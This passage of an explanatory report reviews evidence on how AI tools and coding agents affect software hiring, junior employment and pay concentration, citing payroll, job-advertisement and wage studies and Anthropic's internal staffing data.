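Firms also hired about 13% fewer experienced software engineers from outside, while the number of these jobs filled by existing staff didn't change detectably. This may be because existing staff know the firm's code, which would make them harder to replace. However, Raymond and Dillon point out that fewer openings at other firms also make it harder for existing staff to leave, which may weaken their position in pay talks.

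AI could also have led firms to hire more engineers abroad by helping distant teams understand a company's code. Raymond and Dillon found no sign of a shift to India, the most common offshore location, though their estimates for India were very imprecise.

### Young workers in American payroll records

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the best-known evidence on young workers, using records from the payroll company ADP. The August 2026 version covers 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at firms that remained in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. It ranks all kinds of occupations, not just technical ones, by how much of their work AI could do.

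Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the 40% of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the others (89 workers instead of 110 for every 100 at the start). This shortfall was 15% in July 2025.

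Experienced workers had no comparable shortfall, and overall employment in the sample grew by about 6%. As in the Copilot study, firms reduced hiring instead of pushing more people out. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where people mainly used Anthropic's Claude to do tasks for them, and did not fall similarly where people mainly used it to help with their own work.

These records show that young people in exposed jobs have done worse, but they don't establish that AI is the reason. Another possible cause is the severe disruption to schools and universities during the pandemic, because the most exposed occupations employ more graduates. In the version of the data that goes back to 2018, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues allow for the share of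 graduates in each occupation, this gap shrinks to 9 points. The smaller figure may understate AI's effect, because AI may do the most damage to jobs that rely on what people learn in formal education.

Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13.2 percentage points in ADP's payroll records but only 2.2 points, and possibly zero, in a national survey. The ADP clients in the sample tend to be larger than typical American firms. The direction of the change is therefore better established than its size.

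### Junior staff at firms that recruit for AI

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, searched nearly 200 million job advertisements for roles that involved building generative AI into the firm's operations. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised at least one such role. In the May 2026 version, 10,433 of 281,111 American firms met this definition. Like Raymond and Dillon, they used Revelio's records to count junior and senior staff, so the two studies share any faults in those records.

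Junior employment followed parallel paths at adopters and other firms from 2015 to 2022. From the start of 2023 it fell at adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower than if it had kept pace with other firms. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters since 2015 and continued to do so, so its growth is not evidence that generative AI created senior jobs.

Firms that adopted AI cut junior jobs mainly by hiring fewer juniors. Juniors became slightly more likely to be promoted and less likely to leave, but neither change offset the fall in hiring. Within the same firm and occupation, tasks that AI could do became less common in job advertisements for juniors but not in those for seniors.

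The speed of the fall is surprising, because few firms could have reorganised their work around AI within months of ChatGPT's release. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms may have stopped filling junior jobs that they expected AI to take over soon. Not hiring someone is cheaper than hiring, training and then dismissing them. If firms expected too much of AI, some of the lost hiring could return.

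### Near-zero effects in Denmark

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) report very different results in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. They surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. The workers were in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including software development, accounting and teaching.

Two years after ChatGPT's release, workers who used chatbots had seen no change in earnings or hours compared with similar workers who didn't, and Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out average effects larger than 2%. They also found no change in total hours at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, and could again rule out average effects larger than 2%. Their estimates for software developers alone also showed no clear effect but were much less precise.

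Early-career jobs declined in several of these occupations, much as in the United States, but they declined no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. Early-career workers made up about 8% of employment, and this share had fallen by about 0.6 percentage points. Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out an effect of more than a third of a percentage point at encouraging workplaces, which were 43% of the total. Even an effect of that size would explain only 0.43 × 0.33, or about 0.14 points, of the fall.

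### Why the studies disagree

The studies cover different uses of AI. In the Copilot study, firms generally bought licences for most of their technical staff, while adopters in Hosseini and Lichtinger's study were recruiting people to build AI into their operations. A Danish workplace counted as an adopter if it encouraged staff to use chatbots. Even where employers also provided their own chatbot and training, only 28% of workers used a chatbot every day. Such light use could easily leave hiring unchanged.

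The studies also measure different outcomes. A 29% fall in technical hiring amounts to less than 0.2% of the average firm's total workforce each quarter, so a study of total hours with a margin of 2% could easily miss it. The Danish results on early-career jobs are harder to reconcile with the American ones. A 9% fall in those jobs, like the one at American adopters, would have lowered an 8% share by about 0.7 percentage points, and Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out a fall half that size.

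Much of the remaining disagreement comes from the slump in technical hiring that began before most firms had any AI tools. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?* (2025), software vacancies more than doubled during the boom that peaked in 2022, then fell faster than vacancies in other fields. Technical hiring at the firms in Raymond and Dillon's study began to fall in March 2022, just as American interest rates started to rise and ten months before the firms could buy Copilot. Even at firms that never bought it, the monthly hiring rate fell from 2.7% of staff at the start of 2022 to 1.8% at the end of 2024.

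Raymond and Dillon estimate how much of the fall in technical hiring Copilot could explain. The average firm in their study made 55.3 technical hires a quarter in 2022 and 39.2 in 2024, a fall of 16.1. The share Copilot could explain depends on which firms its estimated effect applies to.

| Assumption | Hires lost to Copilot, per firm and quarter | Share of the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Every firm had the average effect of a review | 1.7 | 10% |
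| Only firms that bought Copilot because of a review cut hiring | 3.0 | 19% |
| Every firm that bought Copilot cut hiring by the same percentage | 8.1 | 51% |

They conclude that at least half of the fall came from a wider contraction in technical work. That minimum is uncertain, because firms that would have bought Copilot without a review may have cut their hiring by more or less than the others. Higher interest rates may have contributed, along with the end of the pandemic hiring boom and a tax change that made software development more expensive. CIO Dive reports that an economist at the job site Indeed also blames overstaffing after the pandemic for part of the weak hiring in technology.

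A slump of this kind can mislead researchers who compare occupations. If higher interest rates hit software firms harder than hospitals, programming jobs will do worse than nursing jobs even if AI has no effect. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, accept that interest rates affect employment overall but doubt that they explain why young people in jobs exposed to AI did so much worse. When they allowed for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, the gap in the payroll records was almost unchanged at 18 points. But that measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss part of the effect on office work.

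The gap has also kept growing since interest rates stopped rising. By November 2022, exposed jobs had lost all their relative gains from the pandemic boom, and they have since fallen about 17 points further behind. If the gap only reflected the end of the boom, it should have stopped growing once those gains were gone. Excluding technology firms or computing jobs also changes the results little, so a slump confined to the technology industry can't explain the whole pattern.

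Comparing firms that adopt AI with those that don't creates a different problem, because adopters were already growing faster. Raymond and Dillon show that such a comparison can seem to show both that AI destroys jobs and that it creates them, even for the same firms. Firms that later bought Copilot had hired heavily in 2021. After November 2022, their technical hiring was 10.1% lower relative to other firms than it had been before, but their technical headcount was 6.7% higher by the same comparison, because most of the people they had hired in the boom were still there. Both changes had begun before Copilot went on sale.

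In Hosseini and Lichtinger's study, the firms that adopted AI were about five times as large as other firms and much more likely to be in technology. Hosseini and Lichtinger compared juniors with seniors at the same firm, which removes the influence of anything that affects both equally. They also found no sign that junior employment at adopting firms was unusually sensitive to interest rates. These checks make their result more convincing, but something else that mainly affected juniors at adopting firms could still explain it.

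If firms cut junior hiring because they expect AI to improve, comparing adopters with non-adopters will miss any cuts that both groups make. Humlum and Vestergaard mention such hiring freezes as one possible reason for the Danish decline. Comparing occupations would capture these cuts, but also the effects of interest rates and other differences between occupations. AI may therefore have reduced junior hiring by more than the adopter studies show but less than the gap between occupations suggests.

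### Hiring since agents arrived

Raymond and Dillon's data end in June 2025, and their main results cover the first year after reviews that mostly took place in 2023. At that time, Copilot mainly completed lines of code and answered questions. Businesses couldn't buy Claude Code with central controls for company accounts until August 2025. Coding agents like Claude Code could replace more junior work or begin to replace senior work. They could also make software so much cheaper that firms hire more people to produce it.

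The results also describe individual firms, not the whole labour market. If a bank turns away ten junior engineers and smaller companies hire all ten, the total number of junior jobs stays the same even though the bank's hiring has fallen. But if a firm uses Copilot to win customers from its rivals, the rivals may cut jobs that the study doesn't count. Small and young firms, which the study barely covers, may also expand faster because software is cheaper.

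Demand for developers has partly recovered as AI agents have spread. FRED's *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States* (2025) shows software job advertisements about 33% below their February 2020 level in early December 2025. According to Indeed Hiring Lab, they were 27.5% below that level by June 2026, while advertisements for all jobs had roughly returned to theirs. Software's share of job advertisements has also been growing in most large developed economies, though not in Germany or France.

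*Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reported in October that US advertisements for software jobs had risen almost 15% since late February 2025, while advertisements for all jobs had fallen 7%. Senior positions made up most of the recent growth. Over the year to October, the share of proposed code changes on GitHub that involved an AI agent rose from less than a tenth to a third. The recovery is evidence against the idea that agents have already made most developers unnecessary. It doesn't prove that agents create jobs, since software hiring had fallen far beforehand.

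Young developers have not shared in the recovery. Employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% from 2024, according to Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, as cited by Tech Times UK. Job advertisements can rise while young developers' employment falls, because not every advertisement leads to a hire and firms can hire senior developers where they might once have hired juniors.

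If this continues, seniors may become scarcer, but the payroll records don't yet show a general surge in hiring of experienced workers. In the most exposed two fifths of occupations, employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10% between November 2022 and June 2026. In less exposed occupations, employment grew by 5% to 16%, depending on the age group. Experienced workers in exposed jobs have therefore avoided the losses of their younger colleagues, but their employment hasn't grown faster than that of experienced workers in less exposed jobs.

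## Whether pay has concentrated

Firms competing for a few hard-to-replace engineers would have to pay them more, even without hiring more of them. Pay records are therefore a more direct test of the third claim than hiring records. But a rise in average pay would not be enough to support the claim, which is that a few people's pay has risen faster than everyone else's.

### Advertised pay and the mix of jobs

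Advertised pay has risen faster in the US occupations most exposed to generative AI than in the least exposed, which at first sight suggests that AI has raised pay a lot. In September 2026 Jack Kennedy, an economist at the job site Indeed, sorted occupations by the share of their skills that generative AI could perform or reshape. Advertised pay had risen about 46% since 2021 in the most exposed third and 25% in the least exposed third, according to Four-Leaf's *Is AI pushing pay down?* (2026). The most exposed third includes software development, data analysis, marketing and banking, and the least exposed includes nursing, food service and cleaning. Pay in the two groups moved together for a year after ChatGPT's release, and the gap opened around 2024.

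Duprey (2026), in *AI Is Hollowing Out Software Jobs*, takes these figures to mean that firms are bidding up senior engineers who can use AI. But the mix of advertised jobs also changed. Among advertisements that stated a salary in the most exposed occupations, the share for entry-level jobs fell from 29% in 2021 to 10% in 2026, the share for mid-level jobs fell from 49% to 43%, and the share for senior jobs rose from 22% to 47%.

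Suppose entry-level jobs paid $80,000, middle ones $120,000 and senior ones $170,000 in both years. In thousands of dollars, the average advertised salary would be

2021: 0.29 × 80 + 0.49 × 120 + 0.22 × 170 = 119.4

2026: 0.10 × 80 + 0.43 × 120 + 0.47 × 170 = 139.5

The average rises by 17%, although the pay for each job is unchanged. Economists call this a composition effect. With these invented salaries, a 25% raise for every job would bring the total rise to 46%, since 1.17 × 1.25 is 1.46. The least exposed occupations also shifted towards senior jobs, by about a third as much, so part of their 25% rise came from this shift too.

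Kennedy made three estimates of how much faster advertised pay grew in occupations exposed to AI after ChatGPT's release. The extra growth was 5.7% after adjusting for the mix of occupations, and 4.7% when he compared the same job title over time. It was 2.4% when he held the mix of seniority within each occupation constant, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

The 2.4% estimate may understate AI's whole effect on advertised pay. Kennedy warns that if AI is one reason firms advertise fewer junior jobs, controlling for seniority "may tend to over-correct" by removing part of that effect. But 2.4% is the more relevant figure for bargaining power, because a senior engineer doesn't get a raise when the firm stops advertising for juniors. The drop from 5.7% to 2.4% shows only how much of the premium came from a larger share of senior jobs. It doesn't show what those jobs involve, so it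 doesn't establish Duprey's interpretation that employers mostly pay extra for experience in directing AI.

The study's closest measure of concentration is its breakdown of pay by seniority. Since 2021, advertised pay for senior jobs has risen 45% in exposed occupations and 28% in less exposed ones, while at entry level the gap is only 2 points. Kennedy treats this as suggestive because most of the estimates were not statistically significant. When he measured from 2022 instead, the gap was much more even across levels and reached about 5 points at entry level, so some of the senior advantage seems to date from the hiring boom before ChatGPT. Senior jobs also now make up nearly half of the advertisements in these occupations, so their higher pay is spread across many workers.

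Part of the gap may also have little to do with AI. Indeed Hiring Lab found that posted pay rose 2.9% for salaried jobs and 1.7% for hourly jobs in the year to the first quarter of 2026. Most software and banking jobs are salaried, while many cleaning and food service jobs are hourly, so anything that favours salaried work in general will make exposed occupations look better. InContext's *Is AI affecting Indiana's labor market?* also found advertised pay rising faster in exposed occupations, using a different set of advertisements, but the mix of salaried and hourly jobs could affect that average too.

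### Slower pay growth in eleven occupations

Edlich and Slok (2026), two economists at the investment firm Apollo Global Management, found evidence of the opposite in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*. They used records of what people do with Claude to estimate the share of each occupation's tasks that workers were already doing with AI, and called an occupation highly exposed if that share was at least half. They then compared average inflation-adjusted pay in highly exposed occupations with pay in other occupations, for 2015–2022 and 2023–2025.

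Pay in the highly exposed occupations grew 6.7 percentage points more slowly, but employment showed no clear change. Edlich and Slok suggest that firms are keeping the gains from AI by holding down wages instead of cutting staff.

The losses were largest in low-paid occupations. In the lowest-paid quarter, exposed occupations fell behind by 10.7 points, while in the highest-paid quarter the estimated loss of 2.8 points could easily be due to chance. The trade publication HR Dive reports that Revelio Labs found a similar pattern, with strong demand for high-wage roles and weaker pay growth in lower-paid jobs with predictable, repetitive tasks. This would widen the gap between well-paid and badly paid occupations by slowing pay growth in the badly paid ones, with no sign of a surge in pay at the top.

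Only 11 of the 321 occupations counted as highly exposed. They employ 5.8 million people, including customer service representatives, data entry keyers, medical transcriptionists and computer programmers. Software developers are not on the list because AI was doing only 29% of their tasks on this measure. In official statistics, programmers mainly write code to other people's designs, while developers also design the software. From 2022 to 2024, average real pay fell 6.1% for programmers and rose 1.3% for developers. This gap is consistent with AI having made coding less valuable relative to design. However, programmers' average pay could also fall without anyone taking a cut if firms promoted their best-paid programmers to developer jobs.

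The 6.7-point result also depends heavily on the cutoff for high exposure, which Edlich and Slok set at 50% of tasks. The effect shrank to 1.9% when they lowered the cutoff to 40%, and to 1.7%, no longer statistically significant, when they raised it to 60%. They describe the main result as lying between these two estimates, but it is more than three times as large as either. If more AI use meant slower pay growth, the strictest cutoff should have given the largest effect. Instead, most of the effect disappears when the higher cutoff removes four occupations (financial analysts, database architects, software testers and statistical assistants) from the high-exposure group.

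The timing is also doubtful. From 2022 to 2024, real pay fell by an average of 0.9% in the 11 occupations and rose by 0.4% across all 321, a gap of only 1.3 points. The average gap over 2023–2025 could reach 6.7 points only if the gap grew very sharply in 2025 or had partly opened before 2022, when few people used AI at work. Smith (2026) cites British payroll evidence that pay in exposed jobs began to fall behind around 2019.

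### What the critics say

*AI暂时还没抢走你的工作，但已经在冲击你的钱包* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that several economists who commented on the study for CNBC were unconvinced. Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the labour movement, thought AI might well reduce demand for some jobs and push down their wages, but he considered the sample too small to show it. He also pointed out that the gap could come from other workers doing better. If AI makes software cheaper, firms and customers can spend the savings on something else, which raises demand for the people who provide it.

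Suppose everyone's pay would have risen 2% without AI. With AI, programmers still get 2%, but nurses and builders get 5% because of the extra spending. A comparison of the two groups would show programmers falling 3 percentage points behind, even though AI had not lowered their pay. Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* (2026) gives a related reason for caution, which is that building data centres may be raising pay for trades that hardly use AI.

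Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, saw no convincing evidence yet that AI had significantly changed pay in any industry or group of workers. He was more persuaded by the evidence on entry-level jobs. But he thinks AI may eventually affect wages in the United States more than unemployment, because workers there change jobs easily and have a weak safety net. A laid-off programmer who can't afford to wait for a similar job may soon accept a lower-paid one.

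David Autor, also at MIT, objected to exposure as a measure because it doesn't measure whether AI takes over the expert part of a job, as computers did for inventory clerks, or the easy part, as they did for accounting clerks. Edlich and Slok themselves cite a finding that fits this objection. The accounting firm PwC analysed more than a billion job advertisements and found that wages grew much faster in roles where AI complements expertise than in roles where it lowers the skill needed to enter. If pay rose a lot in one kind of role and fell a lot in the other, the average across both could show almost no effect.

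The wage data are also hard to use for tracking change. The Apollo study uses the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics, a survey that covers about 1.1 million workplaces but collects their answers over three years (dataset guide, *OES/OEWS*). Berger (2026), in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)*, asked how researchers should use this survey to study AI and wages.

Suppose restaurants raised cooks' pay by 9% at the start of 2022, then gave no more raises. If each year's figure were a plain average of three years' answers, cooks' pay would appear to be 3% above its 2021 level in 2022, 6% above it in 2023 and 9% above it in 2024. Programmers would seem to fall behind cooks after ChatGPT's release because of raises given before it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which runs the survey, adjusts older answers for general wage growth, but this can't fully correct for an occupation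 whose pay moved differently from the rest. This matters because pay rose unusually fast in the tight labour market after the pandemic.

Other studies did not find slower pay growth in occupations exposed to AI. The fund company Vanguard found that real wages had risen 3.8% in the most exposed occupations, faster than in less exposed ones, according to Human Progress. The Dallas Fed found no link between exposure and pay growth across 205 occupations, though pay in computer systems design had risen 16.7% since autumn 2022, against 7.5% nationally. It also found that exposed occupations tend to have a larger experience premium, the percentage by which experienced workers out-earn beginners. The premium was 40% in the median occupation. AI did not create the premium, since many exposed occupations rewarded experience long before it.

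Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues, in *Labor, Despite AI*, found that workers exposed to AI gained on average relative to others, especially in occupations where firms developed their own AI instead of buying it ready-made. In their model, people produce data as they work, and the firm needs that data to make its AI useful. A claims specialist at an insurer, for example, would be valuable both for settling claims and for making decisions that train the insurer's AI. The specialist's gain might be temporary if the AI eventually learned to settle claims without them.

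These results conflict partly because the studies measure different things. Kennedy used the pay firms offered to new recruits, while Edlich and Slok used the average pay of everyone in an occupation. Kennedy also ranks software developers among the most exposed workers, while Edlich and Slok place them well below high exposure. None of the studies offers strong evidence that AI has changed pay much in either direction, and averages for whole occupations can't show which workers within them gained.

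### The best-paid developers and the typical one

A more direct test is whether the pay gap between the best-paid software developers and the typical one has widened. The Bureau publishes developers' pay at several percentiles. A tenth of developers earn less than the 10th percentile, half earn less than the median, and a tenth earn more than the 90th percentile.

| Pay of US software developers | May 2022 | May 2024 | Change |
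|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | $71,280 | $79,850 | +12% |
| Median | $127,260 | $133,080 | +5% |
| 90th percentile | $198,100 | $211,450 | +7% |

Prices rose by about 7% over these two years, so in real terms pay barely kept up at the 90th percentile, fell slightly at the median, and rose at the 10th percentile. The 90–10 ratio fell from 2.8 to 2.6. Pay at the 90th percentile rose slightly relative to the median, but these figures do not show pay concentrating in a small elite.

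The gain at the bottom may be another composition effect. Suppose a firm's ten developers earn $70,000, $75,000 and so on up to $115,000. If the firm doesn't replace the two lowest-paid when they leave, the lowest salary becomes $80,000, although nobody has had a raise. The survey is also slow to reflect changes, and both dates come before coding agents were in wide use. These figures can rule out a large early change in the range of ordinary salaries, but not one that began in 2025 or 2026.

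Percentiles also can't detect a change that affects only a handful of people. Suppose a firm pays 1,000 developers $150,000 each, then raises one developer's pay to $20 million. The median and the 90th percentile stay the same, but the average rises to about $170,000, which might lead an outsider to believe that developers in general had become more valuable. Average real pay for developers rose by 1.3% between 2022 and 2024 while the median fell. Large gains among the top tenth could explain that difference, but the gains near the bottom also raised the average.

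These data leave out pay in shares, which is the larger obstacle. The Bureau's survey measures wages and excludes stock awards and many bonuses, and job advertisements usually state a salary. An engineer with a $250,000 salary and $2 million a year in shares would count as earning $250,000. If the firm doubled the shares to keep that engineer, recorded pay wouldn't change. Because the highest-paid workers receive so much of their pay in shares, ordinary salary data can't show whether a few of them now earn far more than everyone else.

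The pay data could be misleading for computer and information research scientists, a category that covers many AI researchers. In the data that Edlich and Slok used, their average real pay fell 9% between 2022 and 2024 while their number grew 14%. Employers may have hired many people at the lower end of the pay range, or paid more in shares and less in salary. But the fall is hard to reconcile with the very large packages that AI companies have offered some researchers, unless the data omit most of that money.

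Pay gaps within firms would be an even better test, because the claim is about how much a firm depends on a few of its own people. Researchers would need each employee's full pay, including stock, and the date the firm adopted AI agents. They could then check whether the top 1% of engineers received a larger share of total pay at firms that had adopted agents than at firms that had not yet done so. US government data don't allow this. Beech (2026) explains in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* that official surveys often record only whether firms use AI and don't link the answers to outcomes for their workers. Large American companies must publish the ratio of the chief executive's pay to the median employee's, but this ratio doesn't show how much engineers earn.

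### What employers pay for AI skills

Employers pay extra for AI skills, although estimates of the premium vary widely. Human Resources Director's *AI skills carry a nearly $18,000 premium, but pay bands aren’t budging* (2026) draws on data from the staffing company Randstad and the labour market data firm Lightcast. Smith reports that PwC puts the premium at 62% for roles that specify AI skills.

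The pay premium in job advertisements that ask for AI skills doesn't measure the raise someone would get by learning those skills, because the advertisements may also come from richer companies or more expensive cities, or seek people with more experience. Suppose a bank in New York offers $180,000 for an engineer with AI skills and a retailer in Ohio offers $120,000 for one without. The difference is 50%, but the retailer's engineer couldn't expect a 50% raise for taking a course in AI.

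Glassdoor's *Conversation starter* compared pay for jobs of the same type with and without AI in the title, using advertisements from January to July 2025. Advertisements with AI in the title offered enterprise architects 7% more ($144,000 against $135,000) and data engineers about 1% more. They offered machine learning engineers 6% less and full stack engineers, who build both the visible and the hidden parts of a website, 12% less. For machine learning engineers, the label may add little information, since almost all of them work on AI. The lower pay could also reflect younger companies offering more of their pay in shares.

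People who already have a job may see little of the premium. IANS's *Over 50 pc AI-exposed workers see stagnant pay despite hiring premiums* (2026) reports on a survey by Indeed in India, in which 66% of employers said they paid significant premiums for AI skills. More than 40% of organisations put the premium for AI roles at between 11% and 30%. But among professionals who worked with AI every day, 36% had seen no change in their pay and 18% had seen it fall. Employers may have exaggerated what they pay, and workers may have compared themselves with the best offers they had heard of. But pay reviews inside firms also seem to lag behind the outside market.

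Kline and colleagues found the reverse at American firms that won valuable patents, where existing staff got the raises and new hires did not. If Indian firms pay newcomers more for AI skills but don't raise the pay of experienced staff, they are paying the market price of a scarce skill rather than paying to keep people they can't replace. An engineer's best way to get the premium may be to find another job, or at least an offer of one.

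In the United States, salary surveys may miss some of the extra pay for AI skills. Human Resources Director reports that employers pay these premiums through bonuses and performance pools, while their pay bands, the salary ranges attached to each grade, lag behind. A firm can give one engineer an $18,000 bonus without raising the salary of everyone in the same grade or changing the salaries it advertises, and it needn't repeat the bonus if the skill becomes common. But $18,000 is a modest raise for a well-paid engineer, and someone irreplaceable could demand more.

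### Whether owners get the money instead

If AI has made firms more productive and few workers have had large raises, the gains may be going to owners. Crosby (2026) reports in *A new low for American workers* that the labour share, the part of output paid to workers, fell to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the Bureau's records began in 1947. It had been 53.7% in the previous quarter. Corporate profits rose by 9%, or $400.9 billion, in the second quarter.

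Most of the decline came too early for AI to have caused it. Crosby's figures and a chart in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) show that the labour share was 66.2% in late 1960 and 63.9% in early 2000, but has mostly stayed between 54% and 57% since 2010. Roughly two thirds of the fall since 2000 had therefore happened more than a decade before ChatGPT. *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) cites the economist Gregory Daco, who thinks the recent productivity gains also predate AI's effects.

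The Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* argues that wages have grown slowly because policy decisions gave employers too much power over typical workers, and that technology has little to do with it. If this is right, AI may still affect pay in future, because workers with little bargaining power will get less of the value it adds.

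Wages can rise even when the labour share falls, because average pay per hour is the labour share multiplied by output per hour. If output per hour rises from $100 to $110 while the labour share falls from 57% to 52.8%, average pay rises from $57 to just over $58. Autor and B. N. Kausik argue that automation can lower workers' share of output while raising their wages.

A standard production formula shows when it happens. Let s be the labour share and k the amount of equipment per worker. Output per worker is k raised to the power 1 − s, so pay is

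w = s × k¹⁻ˢ

Suppose automation lowers workers' share of income, s, from 0.6 to 0.5. If equipment per worker, k, is 8, pay rises from 1.38 to 1.41, because each worker has a lot of equipment and automation makes better use of it. If k is 3, pay falls from 0.93 to 0.87. Owners' share rises in both cases. The formula treats all workers as alike, so average pay could rise even if programmers' pay fell and architects' pay rose.

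Real wages and salaries in the United States fell by 0.4% in the year to June 2026, 凤凰网 reports, while the labour share was also falling. One year is too short to tell whether AI contributed, especially since pay growth was returning to normal after the pandemic.

The labour share doesn't show whether a few engineers have become very rich, because it combines their pay with everyone else's. If AI companies paid 1,000 people an extra $10 million each, the total would be $10 billion, or about 0.03% of an American economy of roughly $32 trillion. That could greatly increase pay at the top of the industry without visibly changing the national labour share. If those people instead made their money from company stock that rose in value after they received it, the gain would not count in the labour share at all.

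## Staffing at Anthropic and the contest for AI researchers

Events inside a few firms give some idea of how much a technology firm depends on particular people, which national pay data can't show. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has published the most detailed account of what happens to staffing when a firm uses agents throughout its work. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied their own employer using its hiring records, logs of AI use, calendars, staff surveys and interviewers' notes on job applicants, and they interviewed 17 employees. An earlier study by Anthropic (2025) relied more on opinion, using a survey of 132 engineers and researchers and 53 interviews.

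### Fewer juniors in a larger company

Between early 2025 and mid-2026, the junior share of Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, and that of its technical staff from 21% to 14%. There was no similar fall outside the technical departments, where juniors still made up 26% of hires and 25% of staff, according to a summary of the study on a Korean developers' forum, PyTorchKR's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026). A general preference for experienced people would probably have reduced junior hiring in the non-technical departments too.

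These are shares of a company that was growing fast. According to the study, as quoted in Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), Anthropic tripled in size in a year, and technical staff fell from 61% to 56% of the total because sales, finance and recruiting grew even faster. Suppose a company with these percentages grew from 1,000 people to 3,000. Its technical staff would rise from 610 to 1,680, and the juniors among them from 128 to 235. This is only an illustration, because the periods behind the percentages don't match exactly, but it suggests that Anthropic employed more junior technical staff in 2026 than in 2025, even though they made up a smaller share of the company.

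The number of juniors hired each month is less certain. Their share of hires fell from 27% to 9%, so the number also fell unless technical hiring at least tripled. Technical hiring did grow, so any drop in the number was proportionally smaller than the drop in share.

Value at Anthropic has not shrunk to a handful of people. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the staff at more than 3,500. If 56% of them are technical and 86% of those are above junior level, the company has about 1,700 experienced technical employees. It probably would not have hired so many if a few people could do the work with agents. But headcount can't show whether a dozen of the 1,700 matter far more than the rest.

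PyTorchKR also reports that Anthropic's revenue per employee was two to four times that of Google and Meta at the same age. This comparison exaggerates what each employee contributes, because an AI company has to spend much of its revenue on computing power.

In an April 2026 survey, roughly one in three managers of machine-learning teams said they had cut back on hiring because of AI, as did one in five managers of software teams. In January 2026, the teams that used Claude most had already begun discussing the falling need for juniors. The percentages start in early 2025, though, so they may include earlier changes with other causes. For example, a company that triples in size in a year needs people who can lead new teams immediately.

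### Six agent hours for every human hour

By August 2026, Anthropic's agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked, and 19 hours in the research organisation. The agents' total counts the hours of every agent that employees directed, including helpers that an agent started to do part of a task, but leaves out any wait of more than 30 minutes. Wilmers and colleagues assumed that employees worked a 40-hour week. In an hour, an agent may do what would take a person five minutes or a whole day, so the ratio doesn't mean that each employee had the help of six extra workers.

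By summer 2026, engineers were also submitting about five times as many code changes as in December 2025. To separate the effect of agents from the company's growth, Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who adopted agents with 74 who had not. An engineer counted as an adopter from the first month with at least five agent sessions. Adopters then added much more code. The study also compared handwritten and agent-written code that the same person had submitted in the same month to the same part of the product. Within 90 days, colleagues had deleted or reversed about the same proportion of each.

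Wilmers and colleagues acknowledge that engineers did not adopt agents at random. An engineer about to start a large new feature has more reason to try an agent and would have written more code anyway. The researchers also warn that more code doesn't necessarily mean better code or more business. The same caution applies to the deletion test, because useless code can survive for years if nobody removes it.

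Claude spent about 80% of the time in employees' sessions waiting for a person. Suppose an agent works for 10 minutes on a task and waits 40 minutes for answers. If the agent becomes twice as fast, the task takes 45 minutes instead of 50. If the person answers twice as fast, it takes 30. Wilmers and colleagues therefore call human attention the bottleneck. In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, Hochstein (2026) points out that they don't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An agent costs little while it waits, unlike an engineer, who is still paid.

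The volume of text that agents produce is better evidence that attention is scarce. Hochstein cites the study's estimates of how long employees would need to read everything their agents wrote in a week. Marketing staff would need 12 hours, legal and policy staff 26, and finance staff 43. Engineers and researchers would need 424 hours, which is more than ten working weeks, so they must trust most of the text, rely on automatic checks, or have other agents review it.

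Employees have started to build systems for this. The share of their Claude sessions spent on "meta-work", such as planning for other agents or setting one agent to check another, rose from 10% to 22%. These shares are rough, because a classifier estimated them from 2,000 one-line conversation summaries, and they cover only Claude sessions, not the whole working day. The median employee also spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier.

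A firm can relieve a shortage of attention by hiring, as Anthropic has done, because each new employee adds another 40 hours of attention a week. The shortage therefore doesn't by itself make anyone irreplaceable. It would concentrate value only if the firm trusted very few people to decide which agents to listen to and which results to accept.

### What hiring managers look for

Anthropic's managers seem to look for that kind of trust. Wilmers and colleagues ran a classifier on interviewers' scorecards for thousands of people hired since 2024, and found that assessments of technical applicants had come to put more emphasis on autonomy and judgement and less on expertise in a particular field. Jack Clark, the company's co-founder, says in an interview quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI* that it hires more people with a lot of experience because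 "the returns on intuition are much greater than before". He says that researchers once needed large teams to run their experiments, and that Claude now does much of that work.

Experience can gain value while expertise loses it, even though the two usually go together. Performance engineers, who make programs run faster on particular chips, are an example. Their skill was scarce and well paid, but Claude improved so much at helping with it that, in one employee's words, it "basically overnight changed what we were looking for". A manager quoted in 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* expects AI's abilities to remain uneven across fields, and so wants people who can move between fields.

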